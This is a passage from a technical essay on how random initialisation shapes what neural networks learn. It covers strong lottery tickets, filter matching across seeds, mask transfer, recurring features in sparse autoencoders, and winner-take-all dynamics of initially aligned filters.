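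Each added weight doubles the number of subsets, because every old subset can be left as it is or extended with the new weight. If a sixth weight is 0.45, there are 64 subsets, and one of the new ones has the sum 0.52 + 0.18 − 0.77 + 0.45 = 0.38, which reduces the error to 0.01. A new weight doesn't always improve the best sum, but the number of sums doubles each time while their range widens slowly, so the gaps between them shrink fast.

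| Allowed error | Candidates needed to find one close weight | Weights needed for that many subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 100 | 7 |
| 0.001 | about 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | about 1,000,000 | 20 |

The last column is a rough guide, since the subset sums bunch together in some places and leave gaps in others. Lueker proved in 1998 that, with high probability, a number of random weights proportional to log(1/ε) is enough for every target between −0.5 and 0.5 to be within ε of the sum of some subset.

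In a network, the sum arises because a signal can take several routes between two units. Pensia and colleagues replace each target connection with a group of routes through intermediate units. Route i multiplies the signal by two random weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, so it adds their product to the sum. Removing the second connection removes that product. The ReLU cuts off at zero, so some routes handle positive inputs and others negative ones. Because of the intermediate units, the random network needs twice as many layers as the target.

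The full theorem covers target networks with l layers of width d whose weight matrices never increase the length of their input. The random network needs 2l layers and a width of about C · d · log(dl/min(ε, δ)), where C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, this one random network contains, for every such target, a subnetwork that matches it to within ε on all inputs of length up to 1. The theorem holds for both uniform and normally distributed random weights.

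Pensia and colleagues also proved that the logarithmic factor is unavoidable for two-layer networks. Roughly, this is because specifying d² target weights to a precision of ε takes about d² · log₂(1/ε) bits, and a mask provides at most one bit per random weight. The random network therefore needs at least that many weights.

Otsuka and colleagues extended the proofs to attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text, and to whole transformers without normalisation layers. They also built such masks for a small synthetic task. The error fell exponentially with width, halving for about every 12 hidden units added.

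A proof that a good mask exists doesn't provide a fast way to find it. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best mask for every dataset. Finding the best weights is just as hard in the worst case, yet ordinary training often succeeds, so this result is only a weak objection to masks in particular.

### Whether this explains ordinary training

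The proofs hold for almost any draw of starting weights, so they make lucky draws less important. The same random network contains a good digit classifier, one that labels every 3 as an 8, and one that has memorised random labels, if networks of the target size can compute these functions. Its weights therefore can't explain why training produces the good classifier and not the other two.

The experiments also suggest that any particular set of starting weights serves mainly as a supply of candidates, and that new random weights do at least as well. The accuracy of double-scoring hardly varied from one random draw to another, but the choice of distribution changed it by five points on ImageNet. In *Pruning Randomly Initialized Neural Networks with Iterative Randomization* (Chijiwa, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021), the search algorithm replaced a tenth of the unused weights with new random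 values every 300 steps on CIFAR-10. This raised accuracy for a given network size. In theory, with enough replacements, the random network needs to be only twice as wide as the target.

The starting weights still affect which individual weights end up in the mask, but they have almost no effect on what the selected weights compute together. In the example with five weights, suppose the second had been 0.60 instead of −0.31. The best subset would then be 0.52 + 0.60 − 0.77 = 0.35. This subset leaves out 0.18 and includes −0.77, although neither weight has changed. Whether a weight is selected depends on the other weights, so it makes little sense to call 0.18 a good weight in itself.

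The subnetwork's function comes from the mask, and choosing the mask is itself a form of learning. Edge-popup uses the same images, labels and error signal as ordinary training, and its score update is the ordinary weight update multiplied by the frozen weight. Zhou and colleagues note that a mask and a seed are enough to store the network. For the masked Wide ResNet-50, the seed is a single number unrelated to ImageNet, while a mask that keeps 30% of 69 million weights can hold about 60 million bits. Almost everything specific to the task must therefore be in the mask. Calling the subnetwork "untrained" is misleading, even though no weight has changed.

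The proofs also do not show that gradient descent finds a good subnetwork, only that one exists. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* compares training to identifying a subnetwork that is already there, but the strong tickets give this comparison little support. If ordinary training worked by finding strong tickets, they should be unusually good places to start. Ramanujan and colleagues trained the weights of their ImageNet subnetworks and compared them with random subnetworks of the same size. The scores were 73.6% and 73.5% for ResNet-50 with normally distributed weights, and 76.8% and 76.5% for Wide ResNet-50. The researchers concluded that strong tickets do not explain Frankle and Carbin's results.

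Christopherson and colleagues found much the same on FashionMNIST. Masks from double-scoring reached 82.5% accuracy before the weights were trained and 83.4% after. Masks from two older methods started near chance but also finished above 83%. A subnetwork's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will train.

Defenders of the view can reply that masks at least show how much selection alone can do. If deleting weights from a random network can produce a decent ImageNet classifier, ordinary training might also work partly by selection. Zhou and colleagues offer some evidence for a link between masks and training. When they froze removed weights at their starting values instead of at zero, the networks usually did worse. They then set a removed weight to zero only if training had moved it towards zero, and left the others at their starting values. This matched the original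 procedure when they removed few weights and beat it when they removed many. Masks seem to work partly because they move weights in the direction training was already moving them.

This makes masking a crude form of training and explains why it can achieve so much. But the view holds only if ordinary training also consists largely of switching weights off. In the wide networks that Jesus and colleagues trained, most weights hardly moved, and those that started large tended to grow. Gradient descent seems to have reached a good solution there without switching many weights off.

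## The view that the task fixes what is learned and chance assigns the places

A third view holds that the data, the task and the architecture determine which features a network learns, and that the starting weights mainly determine which filter holds each one. Two networks trained on the same photographs from different seeds may both learn a filter for vertical edges, in position 12 in one network and position 47 in the other. The position of a feature does not affect the function the network computes, because a standard layer treats all its positions alike.

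If this view is right, two networks trained from different starting weights should end up with nearly the same weights once their filters are put in the same order. A mask found in one network should then work in the other. The features that matter should also appear with every seed. Each of these predictions holds in part.

### Matching the filters of two networks

Before comparing two networks, we have to work out which filter in one corresponds to which filter in the other. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, did this by correlating the filters' responses, and much later work follows similar steps:

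1. Run the same inputs through networks A and B, and record the response of every filter in a layer.
2. Compute the correlation between each filter in A and each filter in B. Correlation ignores the scale of the responses, which is arbitrary for ReLU filters.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Mathematicians call this the assignment problem.
4. Put B's filters in the order of their partners in A, move their outgoing weights with them, and go on to the next layer.

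Suppose that each network has three filters, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

If we match each filter in A to its most correlated filter in B, A1 and A2 both match B1. If we instead start with the highest correlation in the table, we pair A1 with B1, which leaves A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.9. The best of the six possible pairings puts A1 with its second-best match, B2, A2 with B1, and A3 with B3, for a total of 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.3. We therefore swap B's first two filters and leave the third in place.

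A layer of 64 filters has about 10⁸⁹ possible pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. Finding the best pairings for all layers together is much harder, and nobody knows a fast exact method. Practical methods match one layer at a time, so they can miss the best overall solution.

The procedure always returns a pairing, even for two networks with nothing in common, so we need to check the result. The usual check is the loss barrier. We move in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and measure how far the loss rises above the weighted average of the losses at the two ends.

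To see why order matters, suppose that the matched filters in the example are exact copies. A's incoming weights are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, 0), B's are (0, 2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and all outgoing weights are 1. For the input (1, −1), both networks output 2. Halfway between them, the weights are (1, 1), (1, 1) and (−2, 0), and the output is 0. If the target is 2, half the squared error is 0 at both ends and 2 in the middle. Swapping B's first two filters makes the networks identical and removes this barrier.

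Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, measured such barriers for VGG-16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Along the line between two trained networks from different seeds, the error rate rose by about 70 percentage points before reordering and by 3 to 8 points after it. An order worked out at the end of training also gave low barriers between the same two networks when half-trained. But an order worked out from the starting weights did not lower the barrier after training, so comparing starting weights in this way does not show which filters will later correspond.

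Part of the remaining barrier comes from the averaging itself. If two filters' responses have equal variance and a correlation of 0.4, their average has only 70% of that variance, and the signal weakens further with every layer. A correction called REPAIR rescales the responses to make up for this. Paul and colleagues had found that error could rise between a full network and a heavily pruned ticket. But in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) applied REPAIR and found only a small barrier between the two, for tickets with as little as 10% of the weights.

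### Using one seed's mask on another

Frankle and Carbin's tickets did worse with redrawn starting weights. On the lottery view, they did worse because the new weights are not lucky. If chance only assigns the places, the mask keeps the right connections for the task but has them in the wrong order for the new network. Reordering the mask helps separate these explanations because it leaves the new starting weights unchanged.

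Sharma and colleagues tried this with VGG-16. They found a mask from one seed and reordered it for a network with another seed. The second network then reached the full network's accuracy with as little as 7% of its weights. Without reordering, the same masks fell short at every sparsity.

Adnan and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments. They trained two full networks, A and B, from different seeds. They pruned A step by step to obtain a mask, matched A's filters to B's, and reordered the mask to fit B's filters. Then they retrained B under the reordered mask, starting from B's weights at an early point in its first training run. For comparison, they retrained B under the mask in its original order, and A under its own mask, which is the original ticket.

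The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, for the image classifier ResNet20 with 3% of its weights kept. The networks restarted from the weights they had after 50 of 200 epochs (passes through the data). Width is the number of filters per layer relative to the standard network.

| Width | Original ticket | New seed, mask as found | New seed, mask reordered | Share of the gap closed |
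|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.9% | 49.2% | 52.6% | 45% |
| 4 | 74.2% | 68.7% | 71.9% | 59% |
| 8 | 78.7% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 60% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 76.9% | 79.6% | 64% |

Reordering recovered roughly half of the accuracy lost by changing the seed, and more in wider networks, where it recovered most of the loss on CIFAR-10. With 3% of the weights and a width of 8, the original ticket scored 95.8%, the reordered mask 95.6% and the mask without reordering 94.2%. For a VGG11 network with 10% of its weights, the corresponding scores were 91.1%, 91.0% and 89.8%. Much of a mask's value can therefore carry over to weights that were not used to find it, which is hard to explain if that value depended on one lucky initialisation.

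Width could help in two ways. Matching becomes more accurate in wider networks, as their lower loss barriers show. A wide layer also has room for more features, so two wide networks are more likely to learn the same ones. A narrow layer may have to leave out some useful features, and the seed could influence which ones.

The evidence for this view is weakest on ImageNet. With 5% of its weights and a restart after 25 of 80 epochs, ResNet50 scored 68.1% as an original ticket, 60.8% with the mask as found and 62.8% with the mask reordered. Reordering therefore closed only 27% of the gap. Adnan and colleagues suggest that their matching was poor, since it used a small part of the training data and left a larger loss barrier than on CIFAR. They may be right, but the same results could also occur if large networks on a harder task learned partly different features from each seed.

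The results are also much weaker when training restarts from the true starting weights. On CIFAR-100, with 3% of the weights and a width of 16, the original ticket scored 77.5%, the mask as found 76.5% and the reordered mask 77.0%. At a width of 1, the scores were 51.1%, 49.7% and 50.3%. Even the original ticket scored four to six points lower than with a restart at epoch 50, and reordering the mask gained only about half a point. Ten epochs of ordinary training raised the gain from reordering to 2.4 points in the widest network.

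This is a problem for the lottery view, because a ticket's own starting weights were barely better than another network's. It also limits what the reordered masks can show, since they worked well only after B had trained for a while with all its weights. Perhaps it is not yet settled at the start of training which filter will learn which feature. The order used for B comes from a run in which all its weights could change, and when 97% of them are missing from the first step, the features may end up in other filters.

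Adnan and colleagues have some evidence on when the places are settled. Using the narrowest network on CIFAR-10, they matched the fully trained A to B after 5 of B's 200 epochs. With 10% of the weights kept, the mask reordered by this early matching scored 89.2%, compared with 89.5% for matching at the end of training and 88.8% for no reordering. Part of the assignment may therefore be in place by epoch 5, although these differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

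Reordering the mask does not reproduce A's function in B. Adnan and colleagues took one mask that kept 10% of the weights, reordered it for five different seeds and trained the five networks on CIFAR-100. These networks disagreed with each other on 27.8% of the test images, compared with 11.7% for retrained copies of the original ticket and 25.9% for networks pruned separately from five seeds. The reordered networks were less accurate individually than the copies of the ticket but more accurate as a group (77.9% against 76.0%), presumably because they made different mistakes. Networks that get more than a quarter of the images wrong have plenty of room to disagree, but the seed still evidently affects more than the order of the filters.

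### What masks take from the data

If the task determines what a network learns, the network's pruning masks should reflect the structure of the data. Pellegrini and Biroli examined this in *Sifting out the features by pruning* (2021), using a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. They trained it on 1.3 million ImageNet images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. In each round of pruning, they removed 30% of the remaining weights and reset the rest to the values they had after 1,000 training steps.

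Such a network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so it would learn equally well if we scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. After pruning, the remaining connections in the first layer mostly joined each neuron to a small patch of the image. With 1% of the weights left, random pruning would have left a neuron about 31 of its 3,072 connections. Some neurons kept far more, and removing these neurons hurt accuracy most. Their masks formed spots and short lines, often horizontal or vertical, and many had positive weights next to negative ones. These are edge detectors like those in convolutional networks, and similar ones appeared in different parts of the image. Accuracy rose from below 9% to above 12%, which is low but far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

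This pattern must have come from the photographs, because neither the architecture nor the random weights could have supplied it. It faded when Pellegrini and Biroli used less data. With the smallest datasets, down to 2% of the images, the number of connections per neuron looked the same as under random pruning, the connections were no longer local, and pruning no longer improved accuracy. They suggest that small datasets leave more random variation in the trained weights. If so, the task's influence relative to the seed's should grow with the amount of data. Even with all the data, the masks of neurons halfway down the ranking by number of connections had no clear pattern.

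Morcos, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *One ticket to win them all*, asked how specific a ticket is to the dataset that produced it. They found tickets for VGG19 and ResNet50 on one of six image datasets, drew new random weights for the output layer only, and trained the tickets on another dataset. The datasets ranged from small pictures of clothing and house numbers to ImageNet and Places365, a large collection of scenes. Tickets from the two largest datasets did almost as well on each dataset as tickets found on that dataset. Tickets from CIFAR-100 transferred better than those from CIFAR-10, which has the same number of training images but fewer classes.

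Much of what a ticket captures seems to be common to natural images, so we should probably read "the task" in this view broadly. The experiment does not show that the seed is unimportant, because each ticket kept its own early weights as well as its mask. The random tickets used for comparison had both new weights and shuffled masks, so we can't tell whether the weights or the mask mattered more.

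### How many features recur

The most direct test is to count the filters that have a counterpart in a network from another seed. Li and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet, all closely based on AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. Their accuracies were nearly equal, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The share of filters in one network that had no partner in another with a correlation above 0.5 depended strongly on the layer:

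| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters with no partner | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a low threshold, so if the view means that individual filters recur, it clearly fails for the middle layers. In the first two layers, however, small groups of filters often corresponded even where single filters did not. Li and colleagues could predict a first-layer filter in one network from an average of 4.7 filters in the other, and a second-layer filter from 2.5, almost as accurately as from the whole layer. The networks had learned similar sets of patterns but divided them differently among their filters. For the deeper layers, the predictions were poor even when they used every filter.

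Language models have even fewer matching neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared copies of GPT-2 trained from five seeds, using 100 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). For each neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other models and averaged these values. They called the neuron universal if this average was more than 0.5 above a baseline. They computed the baseline by replacing each layer's neurons with random combinations of them, which shows how much correlation would arise if single neurons had no special role. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in the medium-sized model met this standard, and about 4% of those in the small one. The universal neurons tended to have large weights, to be active rarely, and to have a clear meaning. One responded to medical text,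 and another became active when the previous token contained a comma.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison on the small model at several points in training. Universal neurons made up 4.7% of the total a quarter of the way through and 5.7% at three quarters. Removing them changed the model's predictions a great deal, and Nandan and colleagues report that removing all the others changed the predictions very little. The second result would strongly support the view, since it would mean that the neurons that depend on the seed hardly matter. But those neurons make up about 94% of the total, so the result is surprising and needs replication before anyone relies on it heavily.

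Models trained from different seeds seem to agree more in their larger-scale structure. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how four small language models from different seeds respond to different patterns of tokens. The maps had much the same overall shape, including a protruding group that the paper calls the "spacing fin". This group developed differently across seeds, with tokens breaking away from the main body during training in two of the four models.

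Single neurons may be the wrong unit to count, because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, separate networks with one wide hidden layer that learn to reconstruct a model's internal responses. Only a few hidden units are active at a time. Each adds its own direction to the reconstruction, and researchers treat these directions as the model's features. The experiments that follow change only the autoencoder's seed and keep the language model the same. They test the view on the autoencoder, which is also a wide network with random starting weights, but cannot show whether two language models learn the same features.

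Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, gave each autoencoder the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its incoming and outgoing weights both matched those of the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. Two autoencoders with 32,768 units trained on the language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two with 131,000 units trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Overlap rose with longer training but fell as the autoencoders became larger, so the finding that wider image classifiers match better does not extend to all networks.

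Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to this average. About half recurred in at least 95% of runs, and a tenth in at most 5%. The proportions depended on how the autoencoder limits the number of active units:

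| Method | Active units | Variance explained | In at least 95% of runs | In at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Fixed number of units (TopK) | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Fixed number of units (TopK) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Learned threshold per unit | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 whose own weights were still random. The share of stable features fell sharply. Recurrence therefore depends on structure in the data the autoencoders learn from, as the view predicts.

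### The features that do not recur

In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, unstable features, which rarely recurred, were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned word fragments far more often, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases or grammatical roles. Switching off unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones. If the seed affects only features like these, the view needs only a small correction. However, longer training did not remove the unstable features, and their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

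Many unstable features together cover much the same region from every seed, so they are not simply noise. For example, four features at right angles to each other can be turned into four new ones, each made by adding and subtracting all four and halving the result. With suitable signs, the new features are also at right angles to each other, and each has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with each of the old ones. No features would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7, even though either set can be rebuilt exactly from the other.

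Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 from nearly every seed, while the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The data determine the plane, and the seed determines which directions within it the autoencoder learns. In this case, chance affects which features the network learns as well as where it places them, but does not determine what information the network captures.

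The most serious exceptions are important features that do not recur across runs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much the language model's loss rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. They traced this to a single direction that accounts for most of the variance in the model's responses, up to 99.9% in some models.

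An autoencoder can represent such a direction in many ways. For example, it can produce the vector (1.2, 0) with one feature pointing along (1, 0) at an activity of 1.2. It can also use two features pointing along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at an activity of 1, because their second components cancel. Removing either of these two spoils the cancellation, so both look important. If the autoencoder limits only the number of active units, training does not favour the single feature, and every seed can end with a different combination.

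A small penalty on total activity favours the single feature, because it needs 1.2 in total instead of 2. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that such a penalty raised the share of recurring features among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while reconstruction hardly changed. When they instead used no penalty but started one feature along the dominant direction, the share rose from 5.5% to 68%, and reconstruction became slightly worse. The starting direction of one feature therefore changed which features the autoencoder learned, in a case where the task had several equally good answers.

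Features of this kind make up only about 1% of an autoencoder, so random samples of unstable features would mostly miss them. That may explain why Gerasimov and colleagues found unstable features unimportant on the whole.

### What would settle the matter

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an autoencoder trained on a whole dataset and one trained on a random part of it will converge to the same features, apart from their order, as the dataset grows. Besides conditions on the data and the training objective, the theorem assumes that all the best solutions share one set of features and that training reaches one of these solutions. The view discussed here requires the same two assumptions, under which the seed would decide only the place of each feature. The first assumption fails for the dominant direction in GPT-2, because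 many sets of features are equally good.

Good performance does not show that training has met the second assumption. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of text with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference's, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. After 50 million, 29% did.

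For ordinary networks, the main obstacle is that a match can fail either because the networks learned different features or because the algorithm missed the right order. Researchers could test the algorithm by shuffling a trained network's filters, disturbing the weights and checking whether it recovers the original order. If it succeeds even when the disturbed copy differs from the original as much as networks from different seeds differ from each other, then filters it can't match between separately trained networks probably hold different features.

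Comparing three networks, A, B and C, would also test this view. If the task fixes one set of features, matching A to C and B to C should also match A to B. When Sharma and colleagues tried this, the barrier between A and B was much higher than after direct matching, though it fell as the networks became wider. Errors in the two matchings add up, so this result does not rule out a common set of features. If the barrier stayed high in very wide networks, with a matching algorithm that had passed the test above, that would be strong evidence against a common set.

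It also matters how much the unmatched filters contribute to the network's performance. Researchers could remove all of them, retrain only the weights that take input from the remaining filters, and compare the drop in performance with the drop from removing the same number of matched filters. A small drop would support the view even if most filters had no match. If the drop were large and the removed filters could not be reconstructed from groups of filters in the other network, the seed would affect which useful features the network learns as well as where they go.

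## Does a filter's initial overlap with a useful feature decide whether it wins?

Jesus and colleagues suggested that training enlarges small advantages in the starting weights. For whole filters, the main candidate for such an advantage is overlap, the cosine between a filter's weight vector and the direction of a feature the task needs. A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. On this account, the filter that starts with the most overlap with a feature ends up representing it.

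### How close a random filter starts

A filter with d weights is a vector in d dimensions. The squares of its cosines with any d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so their average is 1/d. A random filter is equally likely to point in any direction, so its cosine with any fixed feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d.

With n random filters, the expected value of the largest cosine is at most about √(2 ln n / d). A 3 × 3 filter has 27 weights if its input is a colour image with three channels, and 576 if its input is a layer with 64 channels:

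| Weights per filter | Standard deviation | Bound for the best of 64 filters | Bound for the best of 4,096 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.192 | 0.555 | 0.785 |
| 576 | 0.042 | 0.120 | 0.170 |

The true averages for 64 filters are about a fifth below the bound. In 576 dimensions, even a filter that reaches the bound starts 83 degrees from the feature, nearly perpendicular to it.

Extra width helps only slowly, because the bound on the expected best cosine grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of filters. Going from 64 to 4,096 filters raises the bound by 41%. Doubling its 64-filter value would take 64⁴ filters, or about 17 million. For the expected best cosine to reach 0.5 in 576 dimensions, a layer would need more than 10³¹ filters.

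The same statistics apply to pairs of filters. The cosine between two random filters with 576 weights has a typical magnitude of 0.04, and the bound for the closest of the 2,016 pairs in a layer of 64 filters is 0.16. Random filters of this size are therefore nearly orthogonal, and a filter's initial overlap with one feature is almost independent of its overlap with an unrelated one. Filters with 27 weights can overlap more, and the bound for the closest pair is 0.75.

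Whether a filter wins depends more on its lead over the runner-up than on its own initial overlap with the feature. In a layer of 64 filters with 576 weights each, the gap between the best and second-best initial cosine with the feature averages about 0.016. Starting values of 0.12 and 0.10 are therefore realistic, though their gap of 0.02 is slightly larger than average.

### How a small lead can grow

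Let m be the length of a filter's component along the feature. For a filter of length 1, m equals the cosine at the start, but it can later exceed 1 as the filter gets longer. Suppose first that m grows at a rate equal to its own square, dm/dt = m². The solution is m(t) = m₀ / (1 − m₀t), where m₀ is the starting value:

| Time | Filter A | Filter B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
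| 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| 8.23 | 10.00 | 0.57 | 17.7 |

For most of this time, the two filters are similar. Then A grows rapidly, while B changes little by comparison. If growth is instead proportional to m, so that dm/dt = m, both filters grow exponentially and the ratio of A to B stays at 1.2, so B is at 8.3 when A reaches 10.

Neither equation limits growth. In a real network, growth slows as the filters together represent more of the feature, because the error that drives them shrinks. We can add this effect by multiplying both growth rates by 1 − m_A − m_B, so that growth ends when the two components add up to 1. Under the squared law, A then finishes at 0.68 and B at 0.32, so A's lead grows only from a factor of 1.2 to 2.1 and does not eliminate B.

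If both filters start ten times smaller, at 0.012 and 0.010, A finishes at 0.94 and B at 0.06. A's relative lead is the same as before, but it has longer to grow before the error reaches zero. Under proportional growth, the split is 0.55 to 0.45 at either scale. One filter therefore ends up with nearly all the weight only if growth is faster than proportional and the starting weights are small compared with the trained ones.

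Which growth law applies depends on how a filter's contribution scales with its own weights. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, doubling a filter's incoming and outgoing weights makes its contribution four times as large, so growth is proportional to m while the error is roughly constant. If the filter squared its response, the same doubling would make its contribution eight times as large, and growth would follow the squared law. So for ReLU filters, the most common kind, the simplest calculation gives no runaway winner.

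However, a ReLU filter receives an error signal only from the inputs that activate it, so filters that start in different directions can grow at different rates. Suppose B's exponential rate is 90% of A's. By the time A has grown a thousandfold, B has grown about 500-fold, and A's relative lead has doubled. The starting direction can then matter a great deal, but its effect depends on all the inputs that activate the filter, not only on its initial overlap with the useful feature. In a random features model, by contrast, the hidden filters stay fixed, so the overlap never changes.

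### Networks that learn from a teacher

We can study overlap directly only if we know the useful features in advance. Researchers often arrange this by training a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network whose weights are fixed. Each teacher filter is then a known feature, and the student is over-parameterised if it has more filters than the teacher.

In *Luck Matters*, Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2019) used two theorems about this setting to argue that "lucky" student filters converge to teacher filters while the others become irrelevant.

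Theorem 4 covers a single layer with equally many student and teacher filters, all of length 1. It pairs each student filter with one teacher filter and assumes that no pair starts more than an angle θ₀ apart. Every student filter then converges to its partner if

γ = cos θ₀ − (m − 1) · ε · M > 0.

The number of teacher filters is m. The number ε limits how often two teacher filters are active on the same input, relative to how often one of them is active. M is a constant greater than 1 that depends on θ₀ and on how quickly joint activity changes as a filter turns. Each training step multiplies the bound on the sine of the angle by 1 − ηd̄γ, where η is the step size and d̄ is a positive constant. Starting closer makes γ larger and convergence faster.

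The formula compares the pull of a filter's own teacher, cos θ₀, with interference from the other m − 1 teachers. But there are as many student filters as teachers, so no filter loses. The theorem shows that a good start is enough for a filter to succeed, but it doesn't cover competition between filters, which is the subject of Theorem 5.

Theorem 5 covers a network with one hidden layer and more student filters (n) than teacher filters (m). If m student filters start close to the m teacher filters and the rest respond to largely different inputs, those m converge to the teacher filters, and the outgoing weights of the rest shrink exponentially to zero.

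The training signal for a filter's outgoing weight depends on how much the filter's response overlaps with the teacher's responses and with those of the other student filters. An unlucky filter has almost no overlap with any of these, so training mostly just shrinks its outgoing weight towards zero. As that weight shrinks, the training signal to the filter's incoming weights weakens too, so they stay near their random starting values.

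Tian and colleagues use initial overlap to explain winning tickets. They argue that a ticket's weights belong to filters that started near a teacher filter, so they converge again after a reset, while redrawn weights would probably start in a worse position.

### Whether random filters meet the conditions

The theorems apply to random starting weights only if chance puts filters close enough to the features. We can check this with the overlaps above. At a cosine of 0.12, M is at least 1.34, even if we ignore everything else that makes it strict.

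If the filters have no biases and the inputs are normally distributed, each filter is active on half the inputs and two perpendicular filters are active together on a quarter, so ε is 0.5. With three teacher filters, (m − 1) · ε is already 1. No cosine exceeds 1, so Theorem 4 can't apply at any initialisation.

Negative biases make joint activity rarer. If perpendicular teacher filters are each active on a share p of such inputs, ε equals p. With 20 teacher filters and a starting cosine of 0.12, the condition requires p to be below about 0.5%, so a filter could be active only when its input was at least 2.6 standard deviations above average. For filters with 27 weights and a cosine of 0.555, the limit is about 2.6%. Both limits are generous because they use the bound for the best-aligned of 64 filters, whereas the theorem requires every filter in the layer to start within θ₀ of its partner.

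Tian and colleagues tested their assumption about joint activity on VGG image classifiers trained on ImageNet and found that most biases in the normalisation layers were negative. This shows that filters tend to be active on fewer than half the inputs, which gives the assumption some support, but the finding is as consistent with 30% or 40% activity as with 0.5%.

Theorem 5 is even stricter, because interference now comes from all the other student filters. Its condition requires cos θ₀ to exceed (n − 1) · ε, leaving out constants that only make it harder to meet. With 200 student filters of 576 weights, the bound on the best cosine is 0.136, so ε must be below 0.07%. With 400, the bound rises to 0.144, but the limit on ε falls to 0.04%. Tian and colleagues are right that more over-parameterisation makes lucky filters easier to find, but for a given ε, the cosine their theorem requires grows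 much faster than the best cosine available.

These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so filters that fail them might still converge. To test Theorem 5, Tian and colleagues used 32 seeds to train students with 2, 5 and 10 times as many hidden filters as their 20-filter teacher. They set the starting weights of 20 student filters by mixing the teacher's weights with noise. When these filters started close to the teacher's, their outgoing weights separated clearly from those of the other filters, even if the outgoing weights had been similar at first. When they started far away, which most resembles a random start, the gap between the two groups did not widen, even if their outgoing weights had been given a head start, so the predicted winner-take-all effect did not appear.

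They also trained deeper students from fully random weights, with ten times as many filters per layer as the teacher. For each teacher filter, they found the student filter that matched it best after training and checked how well it had ranked earlier. The eventual winners ranked well early in training, especially after the first epoch. In the lowest layer, most teacher filters ended up with a close match when the inputs were an unlimited supply of random noise, but with a fixed set of examples the match stopped improving after a while. The improvement in rank over the first epoch suggests that the starting weights contain some information about the winner, and that a little training adds a good deal more.

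### Lucky neurons from an ordinary random start

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove a result in *Feature Purification* that does not require any filter to start close to a feature. They mainly study why small, deliberate changes to an input can fool a network, but the first part of their proof follows neurons from random starting weights to learned features.

Each input is the sum of a few features, chosen from d perpendicular ones, plus noise. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the features present. The network has one hidden layer of at least d^1.01 neurons, a minimum of slightly more than one per feature. Each starting weight comes from a normal distribution with a tiny standard deviation σ₀.

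For most neurons, the largest squared component along any feature is at most 2σ₀² log d. Allen-Zhu and Li call a neuron "potentially lucky" if its squared component along some feature is at least 2.01σ₀² log d. It is "surely lucky" if its squared component is at least 2.02σ₀² log d along one feature and below 2.01σ₀² log d along all the others. The two thresholds differ by only 0.5%, or 0.25% in the component itself. In 576 dimensions, both correspond to a cosine of about 0.15.

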